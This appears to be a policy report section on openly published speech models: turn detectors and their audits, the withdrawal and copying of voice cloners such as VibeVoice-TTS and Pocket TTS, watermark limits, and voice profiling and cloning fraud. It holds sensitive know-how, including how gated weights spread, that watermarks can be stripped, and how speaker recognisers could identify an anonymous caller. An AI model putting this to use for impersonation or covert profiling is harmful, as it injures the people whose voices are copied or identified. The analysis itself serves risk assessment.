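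The two lower scores mean different things. SemanticVAD includes cases in which the agent is talking and the caller says "mm-hm" or tries to interrupt. Smart Turn judges only whether a caller has finished, so its 54.6 percent partly measures a task it doesn't perform. LiveKit's benchmark is closer to Smart Turn's purpose. Smart Turn scored 70.9 percent on it, the best result among the eight detectors that Liu and colleagues had not built themselves. The runner-up scored 64.8 percent with about 500 times as many weights. Their own detector, XTurnix, did slightly better than Smart Turn, at 73.7 percent. LiveKit's recordings are evidently hard for all current detectors, and a developer who had read only Daily's figures would overestimate Smart Turn's accuracy on similar calls.

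### Using the training data to explain errors

None of these comparisons explains why Smart Turn makes the mistakes it does. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They trained the same small detector twice, once on 10,000 utterances from Smart Turn's published training set and once on 10,000 stretches of real call-centre conversation. The Smart Turn utterances had fewer pauses on average (5.1 each, against 8.4 in the call-centre speech) and fewer pauses of 0.4 seconds or more (1.2 against 2.1).

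Sharon and colleagues then tested both detectors on CASPER, a public collection of English conversations. The detector trained on Smart Turn's utterances responded too early in 44.7 percent of turns, compared with 6.6 percent for the one trained on conversations. This is probably because people hesitate more when talking to each other than when instructing a machine. A detector trained on few mid-turn pauses mistakes too many of them for the end of a turn.

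This is good evidence about what kind of recordings to collect, but weaker evidence about why Smart Turn behaves as it does. When Sharon and colleagues ran Smart Turn v3 itself on CASPER, its main fault was the opposite one, as it missed 53.7 percent of turn endings and responded early in 22 percent of turns. Retraining it on conversations cut the misses to 7.9 percent but raised the early responses to 44.6 percent. The 10,000 utterances were all complete, whereas Smart Turn's developers also trained it on sentences cut short with a filler, which teach it to wait. Daily has since released newer versions of Smart Turn, and the Tamil test suggests that v3.2 misses fewer endings.

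Even so, nobody outside Daily could have attempted this experiment if the company had published only the weights. By contrast, Helwani and colleagues trained Meta's detector on 350 hours of proprietary recordings, so outsiders can't find out whether those recordings contain more hesitation than Smart Turn's, or whether that explains the higher recall.

A copy of the model that runs locally, by contrast, may be enough to trace a single failed call. In *Bundled inference.VAD false negative depends on 32 ms window alignment*, a post on LiveKit's forum, a developer describes a phone recording in which the caller speaks audibly but the agent keeps waiting. The fault was in the voice activity detector, a copy of Silero bundled with LiveKit's software. The developer reran the detector on the recording and found that its output changed dramatically depending on what audio it had already processed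 and how the speech lined up with its 32-millisecond chunks. A customer of a hosted detector could have reported the failed call, but could have separated those two causes only if the host allowed enough control over the input.

### Repairs that reached the published model

The clearest case of outsiders finding a fault that the developers then fixed is the padding problem in Smart Turn v3.2. Padding is the silence the code adds to clips shorter than eight seconds. A clip of somebody saying "yes" is nearly all padding, so a mistake in handling padding would probably hurt short replies most. Daily credits the community with reporting the problem, which affected training and reduced accuracy. People with only the weights might have noticed that the model did badly on one-word answers, but they would have had trouble tracing that to training.

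It is unclear how much the fix helped, because the 40 percent drop in misjudged short utterances also reflects new recordings that Daily added in the same release. The code and data are public, so an outsider could find out by training the model with and without the fix.

Outside companies also deserve much of the credit for the rise of about six points in English accuracy in v3.1, because they donated the human recordings. The three donors, Liva AI, Midcentury and MundoAI, collect speech for companies that train AI models, so the donation was also good advertising. The recordings were in English and Spanish. Accuracy in the other 21 languages stayed about the same, according to Daily, although several of them had more need of improvement. For those languages, Daily has asked volunteers to listen to clips and help clean up the dataset, which is slower work and brings a company little publicity.

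The improvement for Tamil speakers, by contrast, is a separate download. Santhoshkumar's smaller model is a drop-in replacement for Smart Turn's file and comes with software for using it in LiveKit, but a company that installs Smart Turn will not get it automatically. Open licences make this kind of parallel version easy, which benefits people whose language the original developer has neglected. It also means an outsider can fix a fault for some users while everyone else keeps the original.

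Sentinel, Roblox's detector for signs of grooming, also changed in response to feedback. Roblox made it public in August 2025 (Roblox, 2025). Sentinel compares a user's recent messages with two collections, one of harmless messages and one of messages that moderators removed for endangering children. Each platform must supply its own examples. According to ROOST, after feedback from people outside Roblox, version 2.0 became easier to install, gained a tool for testing it on a platform's own labelled data, and began showing reviewers what led it to flag a case.

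These changes helped other platforms use Sentinel, extending its protection beyond Roblox. They are weaker evidence that having many people examine a system uncovers hidden faults. ROOST doesn't mention anyone discovering a kind of grooming that Sentinel missed, and it gives no accuracy figures for the two versions. Because Sentinel reads text chat, it is only indirect evidence of how outsiders might improve a voice classifier. The new testing tool may matter most in the long run, because it lets each platform measure Sentinel's mistakes on its own users.

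### What auditors can learn without the weights

Researchers have found some of the best-known faults in speech technology without seeing any weights. In a 2020 study, researchers sent recordings of Black and white Americans to five commercial speech recognisers and compared the transcripts. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies of bias in speech systems. These include evidence that commercial recognisers in automated job interviews transcribe second-language speakers less accurately. In each case, the auditors needed suitable recordings and permission to use the service.

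Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used both kinds of audit on the same material, so comparing them can show what access to the weights adds. They used a speech generator to produce 28,800 recordings, in which 24 synthetic voices of different genders, ages and accents read 120 sentences in ten speaking styles. Since every voice read every sentence in every style, a difference between groups can't come from what the voices said.

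The open part of the audit covered ten speech encoders with downloadable weights, including Kyutai's Mimi and the largest version of Whisper. Smart Turn's encoder came from the smallest version of Whisper. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how well those numbers distinguished one sentence from another within each accent group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents ranged from 0.041 to 0.091. All ten encoders did best with General American voices.

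They then looked for a cause inside the encoders. An encoder's numbers vary mostly with the sentence along some directions and mostly with the voice along others. If the two sets of directions overlap, a program that uses the numbers to work out what someone said will also be affected by who is speaking. Shamsaie and Modarressi call this overlap "leakage" and calculate it as Λ = (1/*m*) Σ cos²*θ*ᵢ, where the *θ*ᵢ are the angles between the two sets and *m* is 8, the number of directions in each. Leakage is 0 when the sets are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.56, and encoders with more leakage tended to produce larger differences between groups when simple classifiers used their output (correlation 0.93).

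All of these measurements, and the repair, required the encoders' internal numbers. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a small add-on network to separate the two sets of directions without changing the encoder's own weights. With one encoder, WavLM, leakage fell from 0.29 to 0.08. On real recordings of accented English, the word error rate fell from 28.7 to 23.5 percent for the worst-served accent and from 16.1 to 14.9 percent for the best-served.

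For the closed part of the audit, Shamsaie and Modarressi played some of the recordings to two voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, and marked their answers to comprehension questions. OpenAI's model answered 93.8 percent correctly for General American voices and 88.1 percent for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's scored 94.6 and 89.8 percent. Both models also did worse with some age groups than others, by 3.2 and 2.5 points. Outputs alone were enough to find the gaps, measure them and rule out chance. But the researchers could not tell from outputs whether a model had misheard or misunderstood a question, and they could not attach their repair to either model.

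One Google system generated every voice, so some of the gap may reflect how that system imitates accents, but the ten encoders ranked in almost the same order on 60 hours of real speech. The audit didn't cover turn detectors, so it doesn't show that Smart Turn interrupts callers with Mandarin accents more often than others.

It would be worth auditing whether Smart Turn works less well for some groups of speakers. Lin and colleagues note that turn-detection software relies on assumptions about pause length that fail for some groups, such as people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Daily's accuracy table for Smart Turn v3 gives results by language, but not by accent, age or disability. Auditors would hardly need the weights to fill that gap, since a turn detector outputs only one score. Sending all of Shamsaie and Modarressi's recordings, about 45 hours of audio, to Cloudflare's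 hosted copy of Smart Turn would cost about 90 cents. Auditors who relied on a host would need it to permit the test and keep the model unchanged while they worked, which Perspective's users couldn't count on.

### Faults nobody looks for and repairs nobody installs

Smart Turn gets more attention than most models. Santhoshkumar calls it the most widely deployed open model of its kind, and researchers who publish a new turn detector want to show that theirs is better. They have no such reason to test an obscure classifier, whose weights may stay online for years untested. A large share of models on Hugging Face have no licence, which suggests that many developers publish a model without making it easy for others to use or examine, though it doesn't measure how often models are audited. Even specialists often skip the comparison with earlier work. Sharon and colleagues cite a survey in which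 72 percent of studies of turn-taking did not test their method against earlier ones.

Some audits are unreliable. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report about 12 million voice comparisons by speaker-verification models under 12 names, in conditions such as noise and compressed audio. They acknowledge that they can't confirm which weights ran under some of the names, because the software could fall back on a different file without recording it. The testing code they released can also return a recording unchanged when the simulated compression fails, so a result labelled "compressed" might describe clean audio. Published weights allow an auditor to establish which model was tested, but only if the auditor records a digital fingerprint of the exact file.

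A correct finding also has to reach the people running the model. Pipecat includes the latest Smart Turn weights in its own releases, so developers who update Pipecat also get the repairs. Others may keep an old copy indefinitely. The page for Pipecat's superseded v2 recorded 3,679 downloads in a month, though some of those people may have wanted v2 because, unlike v3, it comes in a format suited to retraining. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of v3, so the two versions' download counts can't be compared. Developers who use a hosted model may not get the repairs either, since Cloudflare lists v2, which lacks the later ones.

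When training data is private, outsiders can't answer some questions about a model's faults, however many people look. Roblox's voice safety classifier has public weights, so outsiders with labelled recordings can measure how often it wrongly flags speakers of different languages or accents. If they found that it flagged one group too often, they couldn't follow Sharon and colleagues in searching training data for the cause, because the 300,000 hours of voice chat are private. The classifier learned from human labels, machine labels and the outputs of a larger Roblox model, and outsiders can't tell which of these introduced a bias.

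Test data are easier to share than training data. Roblox published invented chats to test its text classifier that detects requests for personal information. The chats are full of tricks that users might try to evade it. A similar set of scripted recordings would let outsiders compare voice classifiers without exposing anybody's conversation, although actors reading abuse may not sound much like angry teenagers. Maruf instead gated access to the Bengali podcast clips. Researchers can request them and check the labels, and any speaker can ask Maruf to remove a recording.

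## Can a release be limited or taken back?

If a Bengali speaker asks Maruf to remove a recording, Maruf can delete it from the collection but not from the computers of researchers who have downloaded it. Developers who publish weights have the same problem, and it matters more when the file can copy a voice. Microsoft tried to take back a speech generator after publishing it, and Kyutai put one behind an access form. Developers have also left out components, forbidden certain uses and added watermarks. Most of these measures stop working once someone else posts a copy.

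### How Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice-TTS

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. The model turns a script and a user-supplied sample of each voice into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. A larger version followed a day later. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reported that 24 human evaluators rated VibeVoice above hosted generators from Google and ElevenLabs, so it was probably a substantial improvement on the models people could download at the time.

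On 4 September Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and the project's code from GitHub, a site where developers share software. The same day, one user reposted the weights and a copy of the code that was about two days old. On 5 September Microsoft restored the GitHub page without the code, saying it had found uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" and would keep the page disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

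Nobody could meet that condition once strangers had the model. The sentence was still on the page in early December, but Microsoft has since replaced it with a statement that it removed the code. Its documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, now has the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions.

Microsoft's statement doesn't describe the misuse, give the number of cases or explain how the company found them. The phrase "out-of-scope" doesn't narrow it down much. The model card excluded cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, for purposes such as ransom or getting past a voice check, but also making background music and using languages other than English and Chinese. "Widespread misuse" sounds more like impersonation than background music, but that is a guess. Other developers therefore can't tell whether the misusers could have done the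 same things with an existing voice cloner, which they would need to know to estimate marginal risk.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. In August 2026, the smaller version's weights, about 5.4 GB, were still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*. That version can also clone voices, and Microsoft's documentation still links to it.

Meanwhile, other people kept the larger version in circulation and made it easier to use. Volunteers maintain a copy of Microsoft's code and have added training software that lets users adapt the model to a new language or voice. Eric Bezzam contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, which packages the withdrawn model for a standard Hugging Face library and includes instructions for cloning a voice. AEmotion Studio, which keeps its own copies of Microsoft's VibeVoice models, says its software can compress the larger one while loading it, reducing the memory it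 needs from more than 17 GB to about 8 GB. By August 2026, a newcomer could probably set up the withdrawn model more easily than in the week Microsoft released it.

The copies are legal if the copiers have read the licence correctly. In *VibeVoice-7B*, LeeAeron defends one of them by noting that Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, which permits redistribution. That licence has no clause allowing the publisher to recall copies.

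The withdrawal may still have put off casual users who found that the page no longer worked. LeeAeron's copy had 64 downloads in a month, and another duplicate of Microsoft's larger model had three. But there are many copies, and Hugging Face shows no count for some of them, including Bezzam's, so these figures don't show how many people still use the model.

App developers often copy a model for ordinary reasons before anyone tries to withdraw it. gloam.fm's *LuxTTS (mirror)* is an identical copy of a small voice cloner that the gloam.fm app downloads during setup. The company explains that setup would otherwise fail for every new user if the original were renamed or deleted. When a developer withdraws a popular model, such copies usually already exist.

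### How Pocket TTS escaped its access form

Kyutai ended its rule against publishing voice cloning in January 2026, when it released Pocket TTS, a small speech generator. The model has 100 million weights and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a laptop. Anyone can download a version that can't clone voices. To get the weights that can clone voices, a user has to log in to Hugging Face, agree to share contact information and accept the conditions in Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*. These forbid, among other things, making fraudulent calls and cloning a voice without "explicit and lawful consent".

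OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offers the English voice-cloning weights without the form. OpenEnsemble says it reposted them so that users of its software could install Pocket TTS "without the upstream access gate". It hosts only the one file that the form protected, since its installer can get everything else from Kyutai's own ungated version. Any one person who had filled in the form could release that file to everyone.

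OpenEnsemble says its copy is meant to make installation easier. It credits Kyutai and repeats the rule about consent, so it doesn't appear to want to help impersonators. A second copy, lunahr's *pocket-tts-ungated*, was downloaded six times in a month. *PocketTTS ONNX* offers the weights in another file format, with Kyutai's use policy attached.

This was possible because Kyutai published the weights under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence from the non-profit Creative Commons that lets people copy, share and adapt a work for any purpose if they credit its creator. According to Creative Commons' summary of the licence, *Attribution 4.0 International (CC BY 4.0)*, the owner can't revoke these permissions as long as people follow the terms. Recipients can rely on such a licence even if the owner stops distributing the work, according to a guide from the State University of New York. OpenEnsemble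 could therefore go on sharing the file even if Kyutai deleted its own page.

The form only controls how people get the file from Kyutai, and what they may do with it afterwards depends on the licence. Kyutai's list of prohibited uses doesn't mention republishing the weights. CC BY 4.0 bars people who share a work from adding legal terms or technical barriers that stop others doing what the licence allows. Kyutai can still put a form on its own page because it owns the weights, but OpenEnsemble might have broken the licence if it had copied the form along with them.

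Kyutai could have forbidden redistribution in its licence, which would have given it grounds to demand the removal of copies. But this would have lost some of the benefits of openness. Kyutai lists ten versions of Pocket TTS for web browsers, Apple computers and other platforms, mostly made by outsiders, and people can share converted weights for such versions only because the licence allows it.

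Parrot Engine's *comfytts-models*, a collection of copied speech models, excludes weights gated behind a form "even where the licence would technically permit it". This restraint slows the spread of a model but can't contain it, because an impersonator needs only one copy from someone less careful. Kyutai's form also collects users' contact details, which might help an investigator, though a fraudster could give false details or download the file elsewhere.

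### A missing part is missing from every copy

Copies of a model don't include parts that the developer never published. AEmotion Studio restored the code that Microsoft had deleted from VibeVoice-TTS and posted the larger model that Microsoft had withdrawn. But Microsoft released a later model, VibeVoice-Realtime, without its encoder. For that model, AEmotion Studio has only the 25 preset voices and tells users that they can't make new ones. The volunteers who added training software to VibeVoice-TTS also describe voice cloning as unsupported in VibeVoice-Realtime.

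In December 2025 Microsoft said it supplied the voices in ready-made form partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and invited people who needed a custom voice to contact the team. Withholding part of a model lets the developer consider requests one at a time, which it can't do after publishing the whole model.

An outsider might build a substitute for a withheld component. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports partly replacing the voice component withheld from one released speech generator, using little computing power, though the likeness to the real speaker was limited. That result may not carry over to Voxtral TTS, whose public weights also lack an encoder. vLLM advises Voxtral users to choose a preset voice.

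An impersonator has little reason to build a replacement for a withheld encoder, because that takes specialist skill and may produce a poor likeness. Pocket TTS installs with one command and accepts an ordinary audio file as the voice sample. OpenBMB's *VoxCPM documentation* warns that its downloadable voice cloner can produce "highly realistic" speech that people might misuse. Kyutai withheld its encoder over concerns about consent, and Mistral apparently withheld its encoder to sell cloning. In either case, withholding the encoder does little to protect a person if another public model can copy their voice equally well.

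Withholding part of a model is more useful while the model is clearly ahead of the public alternatives, as Kyutai's main generator was in French in July 2025, but that protection was temporary. Kyutai says that in April 2026, about nine months later, it extended Pocket TTS, its public voice cloner that runs on a laptop, to French and four other languages. Pocket TTS may not reproduce a speaker's voice in French as closely as the older model, so scammers may not have gained everything Kyutai had withheld.

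### Forbidding uses in a licence

A developer can publish the whole model and forbid its misuse. According to its model card, VibeVoice-TTS is "not intended or licensed" for disinformation, live voice conversion on calls, or impersonation without recorded consent. Kyutai's conditions for Pocket TTS overlap with these and also prohibit harassment and invasion of privacy. Voxtral's licence instead forbids commercial use.

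The VibeVoice restrictions conflict with the model's MIT licence, which lets people use the software without restriction as long as they keep the copyright notice. A court might treat the model card as part of the terms, or decide that the MIT licence had already given permission. Kyutai has a similar problem because its licence, CC BY 4.0, allows use "for any purpose". People who accepted Kyutai's conditions through the form may have made a separate agreement with the laboratory, but people who downloaded OpenEnsemble's copy never saw the form. White and colleagues also warn that the law on licensing weights is untested.

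The available evidence on enforcement concerns copying more than misuse. LeeAeron invites any rights holder who disagrees about the MIT licence to send Hugging Face a complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that copyright owners use to have infringing material taken down. The page was still up in May 2026. Microsoft may agree that the copy is legal, or it may have decided that removing one copy among many wasn't worth the trouble. When Microsoft discovered the misuse of VibeVoice-TTS, it announced that it had removed its code, and its statement didn't mention pursuing any users.

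Kyutai doesn't seem to police its terms closely either. On the page that forbids cloning voices without consent, it lists projects that use Pocket TTS, including Sonorus, an add-on for the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to any named character "with their original voice". Kyutai doesn't say whether the actors agreed. If they didn't, Kyutai is advertising a project that breaks its own rule. On the same page, Kyutai disclaims all liability for uses that break the terms, which may protect it even if users ignore them.

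Licence restrictions are more likely to restrain established companies than scammers, but those companies are the least likely to impersonate anyone. A bank that wants to put Voxtral TTS on its customer line has lawyers who will read the licence, and Mistral would know whom to sue if the bank broke it. A scammer already ignores the law against fraud and is hard to find and sue.

### Watermarks on a computer the developer doesn't control

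Kyutai left watermarks out of its downloadable generators because users can switch watermarking off and because its own audio compressor erased every watermark Kyutai tested. Kyutai reports that one of those generators had 185,262 downloads in a month, so a large amount of synthetic speech may have no watermark.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published in 2026, supports Kyutai's first reason. Developers can train a model to mark its output without extra software, but Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that users can remove this kind of mark too by altering the weights. They conclude that open-weight release "fundamentally undermines" reliable labelling of synthetic content.

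Their framework covers only the most capable general-purpose models. This part of the argument also applies to voice cloners, because it depends on who controls the computer, not on how many tasks the model can do. Small models may be easier to alter because doing so takes less computing power.

Unlike Kyutai, Microsoft marked the output of VibeVoice-TTS. According to the model card, every audio file contains an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI generated it. Microsoft still found enough misuse to withdraw the code. The watermark may have helped the company identify fakes, but Microsoft hasn't said so. AEmotion Studio claims that the marks are built into the weights and survive in its copies. Even if that is right, someone who copies the weights later could alter them.

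The model card also says Microsoft logged requests to detect patterns of abuse and would publish statistics every quarter. Microsoft could log requests to a demonstration on its own servers, but not requests to downloaded copies running on other software.

A watermark that is on by default can still catch careless users, but a recording without one isn't necessarily genuine. A bank employee who hears an unmarked voice asking for a transfer would still have to call the customer back.

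### What each measure achieves

The effect of each measure depends on how determined the user is and whether it survives copying.

| Measure | Effect on a casual or law-abiding user | Effect on a determined impersonator | Survives in copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Friction: has to find a copy, and gets no support from the developer | None once copies exist | No |
| Access form | Friction: a few minutes' delay and contact details on file | None once someone reposts the weights | No |
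| Withheld part | Can't clone new voices with this model | Delay, until another cloner is as good or someone builds a substitute | Yes |
| Use restrictions | A legal reason to comply | Possibly a legal claim, if the developer can find them | Depends on the licence |
| Watermark | Marks the output by default | Little or none | Only if nobody removes it |

Withholding part of the model is the only measure in the table likely to delay a determined impersonator for long, and the developer has to choose it before publishing the model. The developer also has to decide before publication whether to use staged release, which widens access step by step. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend considering staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with safeguards. Their example is GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through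 a hosted service, and the developer published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A developer would probably learn more about the misuse of a voice cloner from the hosted stage than from tests by selected partners. Trusted testers can measure how closely the model copies a voice, but they won't use it for scams. Microsoft discovered the misuse of VibeVoice-TTS within 11 days of releasing it. If the public had used a hosted version during those days, Microsoft might have seen the same misuse while it could still close accounts and keep the weights private. It would have had to pay for the servers and make honest users wait for the download. Some misusers would also have waited until the weights came out.

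## What misusers gain from a published narrow model

Microsoft never described the misuse that led it to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS, and there is little public evidence about how people misuse other published voice models. A misuser can use a classifier to infer a speaker's mood, age, gender or identity, build an automated caller that deceives people, or study a detector to learn what it misses. Voice profiling and voice-cloning fraud are both well documented, but investigators have rarely traced either to a published narrow model.

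### Models that infer traits from a voice

Some downloadable models already do what a profiler wants. *Model for Age and Gender Recognition based on Wav2vec 2.0 (24 layers)*, from the German voice analysis company audEERING, estimates a speaker's age and the probability that the speaker is a child, a woman or a man. audEERING's *Model for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition based on Wav2vec 2.0* scores a voice for arousal, dominance and valence, which are roughly how agitated, forceful and positive the speaker sounds. SUPERB's *Wav2Vec2-Base for Emotion Recognition* labels a voice with one of four emotions. SpeechBrain's *Speaker Verification with ECAPA-TDNN embeddings on Voxceleb* (2021) predicts whether two recordings come from the same person.

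Their model cards show far more downloads than the card for *voice-safety-classifier*, the first version of Roblox's abuse classifier. The table also includes a smaller model, audEERING's *wav2vec2-large-robust-6-ft-age-gender*.

| Model | What it infers | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain, speaker recogniser | Whether two voices match | 1,193,125 |
| audEERING, large | Age and gender | 726,169 |
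| audEERING | Emotion, on three scales | 546,244 |
| SUPERB | Emotion, one of four | 104,897 |
| audEERING, small | Age and gender | 64,547 |
| Roblox, first version | Abuse | 3,599 |

These figures are poor evidence of how many people use a model, because a single server that fetches the file whenever it restarts can add thousands of downloads. They also vary widely. Hugging Face listed the larger age and gender model at 53,400 downloads a month at one time and 1.26 million at another. The figures also don't show what people want the model for. A transcription service needs a speaker recogniser to label who said what, and a researcher might use an age model to check that a dataset includes enough older speakers.

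Withholding a classifier for one trait achieves little if a related model is public. *Voice gender classifier* is a published speaker recogniser with a single added layer, trained to tell men from women, which it does with 98.7 percent accuracy. The recogniser's output already contained the information, so one layer was enough to extract it. *Empathic Insight Voice Small*, a set of emotion models from the non-profit research group LAION, attaches small networks to a version of Whisper, the family of speech recognisers that also supplied Smart Turn's encoder.

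Running such a model also takes little computing power. audEERING's *MobileNetV4*, a compressed emotion model, processes ten seconds of audio in 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 670 for the larger model it learned from. At that speed, one processor could handle speech from about 1,400 people at once. The compressed model detects agitation (arousal) nearly as well as the larger one, but is clearly worse at detecting whether the speaker is pleased (valence). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings, it scores 0.72 for arousal and 0.50 for valence, against 0.74 and 0.64 for the larger model.

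Misusing a small voice model can take little money and no programming skill. *Gender/Speech Emotion Estimator* (Reuter, 2026) provides a free web page at the University of Vienna that accepts a batch of recordings and exports gender and emotion estimates as a spreadsheet. By contrast, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models are expensive to run and retrain.

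### Identifying an anonymous speaker

A speaker recogniser can do more serious harm to one person than an emotion classifier can. SpeechBrain reports an equal error rate of 0.80 percent for its speaker recogniser, which means that at one threshold the model accepts 0.80 percent of strangers and rejects the right person 0.80 percent of the time. The test recordings came from celebrity interviews, and SpeechBrain gives no warranty for other recordings, so a muffled phone call would probably produce more errors.

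The model is much more useful for identifying a speaker within an office than within a large population. Suppose someone compares an anonymous radio caller's voice with 10,000 named voices collected from online videos. Even at a false match rate of 0.8 percent, the model would return about 80 false matches, along with the true one if the caller is in the collection, which is too many to identify anyone without further work. But a company that wants to know which of its 200 employees spoke to a journalist would expect only one or two false matches, and it could then check who had access to the leaked documents.

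The company could do this without a published model, by hiring a forensic laboratory or asking a manager who knows everyone's voice. But using downloaded weights is cheaper than hiring a laboratory and avoids involving anyone who might refuse or later talk about it. There is no documented case of an employer doing this with an open recogniser, but an employer that succeeded would have no reason to disclose it.

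### Who profiles voices, and with whose software

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in November 2025. They report that 81.3 percent of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a conversation is going well or badly. Union representatives from eight call centres told them that the resulting scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 percent.

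It is unclear how much of this is profiling by voice. Managers and software suppliers usually tell staff that the system analyses only the technical content of a call, which a program could do from a transcript. Many of the representatives suspected that tone mattered too, and that an accent might lower a score. Agents can't check, because employers don't make the scoring criteria clear. Pannini and Benassi name no suppliers, so their research doesn't show whether any of the software includes an open model.

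Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and probate, began scoring every staff call in late summer 2026. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which retells a report in *The Guardian*, says the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail. One worker called the monitoring "dystopian". The company replied that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. The system uses an OpenAI model, probably a general-purpose one on OpenAI's servers rather than a downloaded narrow classifier.

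Employers could buy software marketed as detecting emotion in speech long before Hugging Face existed. iOCO's *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a South African reseller's press release, promotes a product called AuthentIQ that displays a caller's emotions on the agent's screen. iOCO recommends it for call centres, hiring and fraud detection, and traces the technology to an investigation tool from the 1990s. audEERING restricts its published emotion model to research, but the model card offers a commercial licence for one trained on much more data. audEERING's *What the voice reveals* (2026) describes the company's current product for predicting expression and age.

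A large employer would therefore probably buy a supported product instead of assembling one. A licence may discourage it from using the free version, but it has legal alternatives. SpeechBrain's *Emotion Recognition with wav2vec2 base on IEMOCAP* (2021), for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. By contrast, the terms for NVIDIA's Audio2Emotion, a model for animating the faces of digital characters, forbid using it "for the purpose of emotion recognition", although the model works by recognising emotion in speech. The clause gives NVIDIA legal grounds to object if a call centre adopts the model, but it doesn't make the weights any less capable of recognising emotion.

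The best-documented use of voice profiling is by border authorities. Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect-recognition software called DIAS on asylum seekers who lack reliable identity documents. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains that the applicant describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The software returns probabilities, such as 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi. A caseworker can use a surprising result to question the applicant about where they come from.

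The office used DIAS in 29,632 cases in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023, but only 2,431 in the first half of 2024, according to Riemer, Rau and Schalast (2026), in *Registration of the asylum application*. In that last period, 91 percent of the results supported the applicant's account. The office says the software recognises dialects correctly up to 85 percent of the time. At that rate it would contradict some truthful applicants, who may account for many of the other 9 percent. Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplied most of the training data, said in AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify Farsi, Dari and Pashto.

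Withholding a small open model would hardly slow a government that wants to profile voices, because it can buy or build the tools. DIAS runs on software licensed from Nuance, a commercial speech company, and the German office built its dialect models from its own recordings and data it had bought. In 2019 *The Intercept* reported that American prisons were collecting prisoners' voiceprints with software from Securus, a prison telephone company.

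None of these organisations has said that it uses an open narrow model, and the suppliers whose names are public mainly sell proprietary products. Open models could still be in use, because a supplier could put SpeechBrain's emotion classifier inside its own product and the call centre's staff would have no way of knowing. Microsoft's model catalogue includes *audeering-wav2vec2-large-robust-12-ft-emotion-msp-dim*, which lets customers run audEERING's emotion model on Microsoft's cloud.

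Publication probably makes the most difference to people no supplier would want as customers. A controlling husband could use the model to score his wife's phone calls, or a landlord could try to guess the age and origins of people who leave messages about a flat. They would need recordings, but they wouldn't need a contract or a budget. These examples are hypothetical, and this kind of misuse would rarely be discovered.

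### Automated callers and copied voices

Scammers can easily replace any one turn detector, so publishing another helps them very little. Even if they paid Cloudflare to run Smart Turn, turn detection for 10,000 five-minute calls would cost them about $17. No reported voice fraud is known to have depended on good turn-taking.

Copying the voice matters far more. In *莫让人工智能“偷声”击穿社会信任* ("Don't let AI 'voice theft' destroy social trust"), a commentary for China's state news agency Xinhua, Wang (2026) warns that a dozen or so seconds of speech are enough to copy a person's voice and that criminals already use such copies for fraud. In February 2025, callers who sounded like the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent them nearly €1 million, which the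 police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. That summer, an impostor using a copy of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

Investigators have not publicly identified the voice-cloning tool used in either case. In the best-known earlier case, in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In that case, analysts matched the audio to ElevenLabs, which runs its voice generator on its own servers, and the company suspended the account responsible.

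In May 2025 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter discovered that train announcements were using a synthetic voice built from her recordings, which she said she had never agreed to. A rule against publishing voice cloners wouldn't have helped her, because the voice was supplied by ReadSpeaker, another commercial company, and she had made the recordings for it.

The tool was commercial in two of these four cases and unknown in the other two. People also misused VibeVoice-TTS, a downloadable model, though Microsoft's account describes no specific case. Four prominent cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show that most voice fraud relies on hosted services. Hosted tools are also easier to identify because the host has customer records, while fraud with open models would mostly be among the cases where the tool is unknown.

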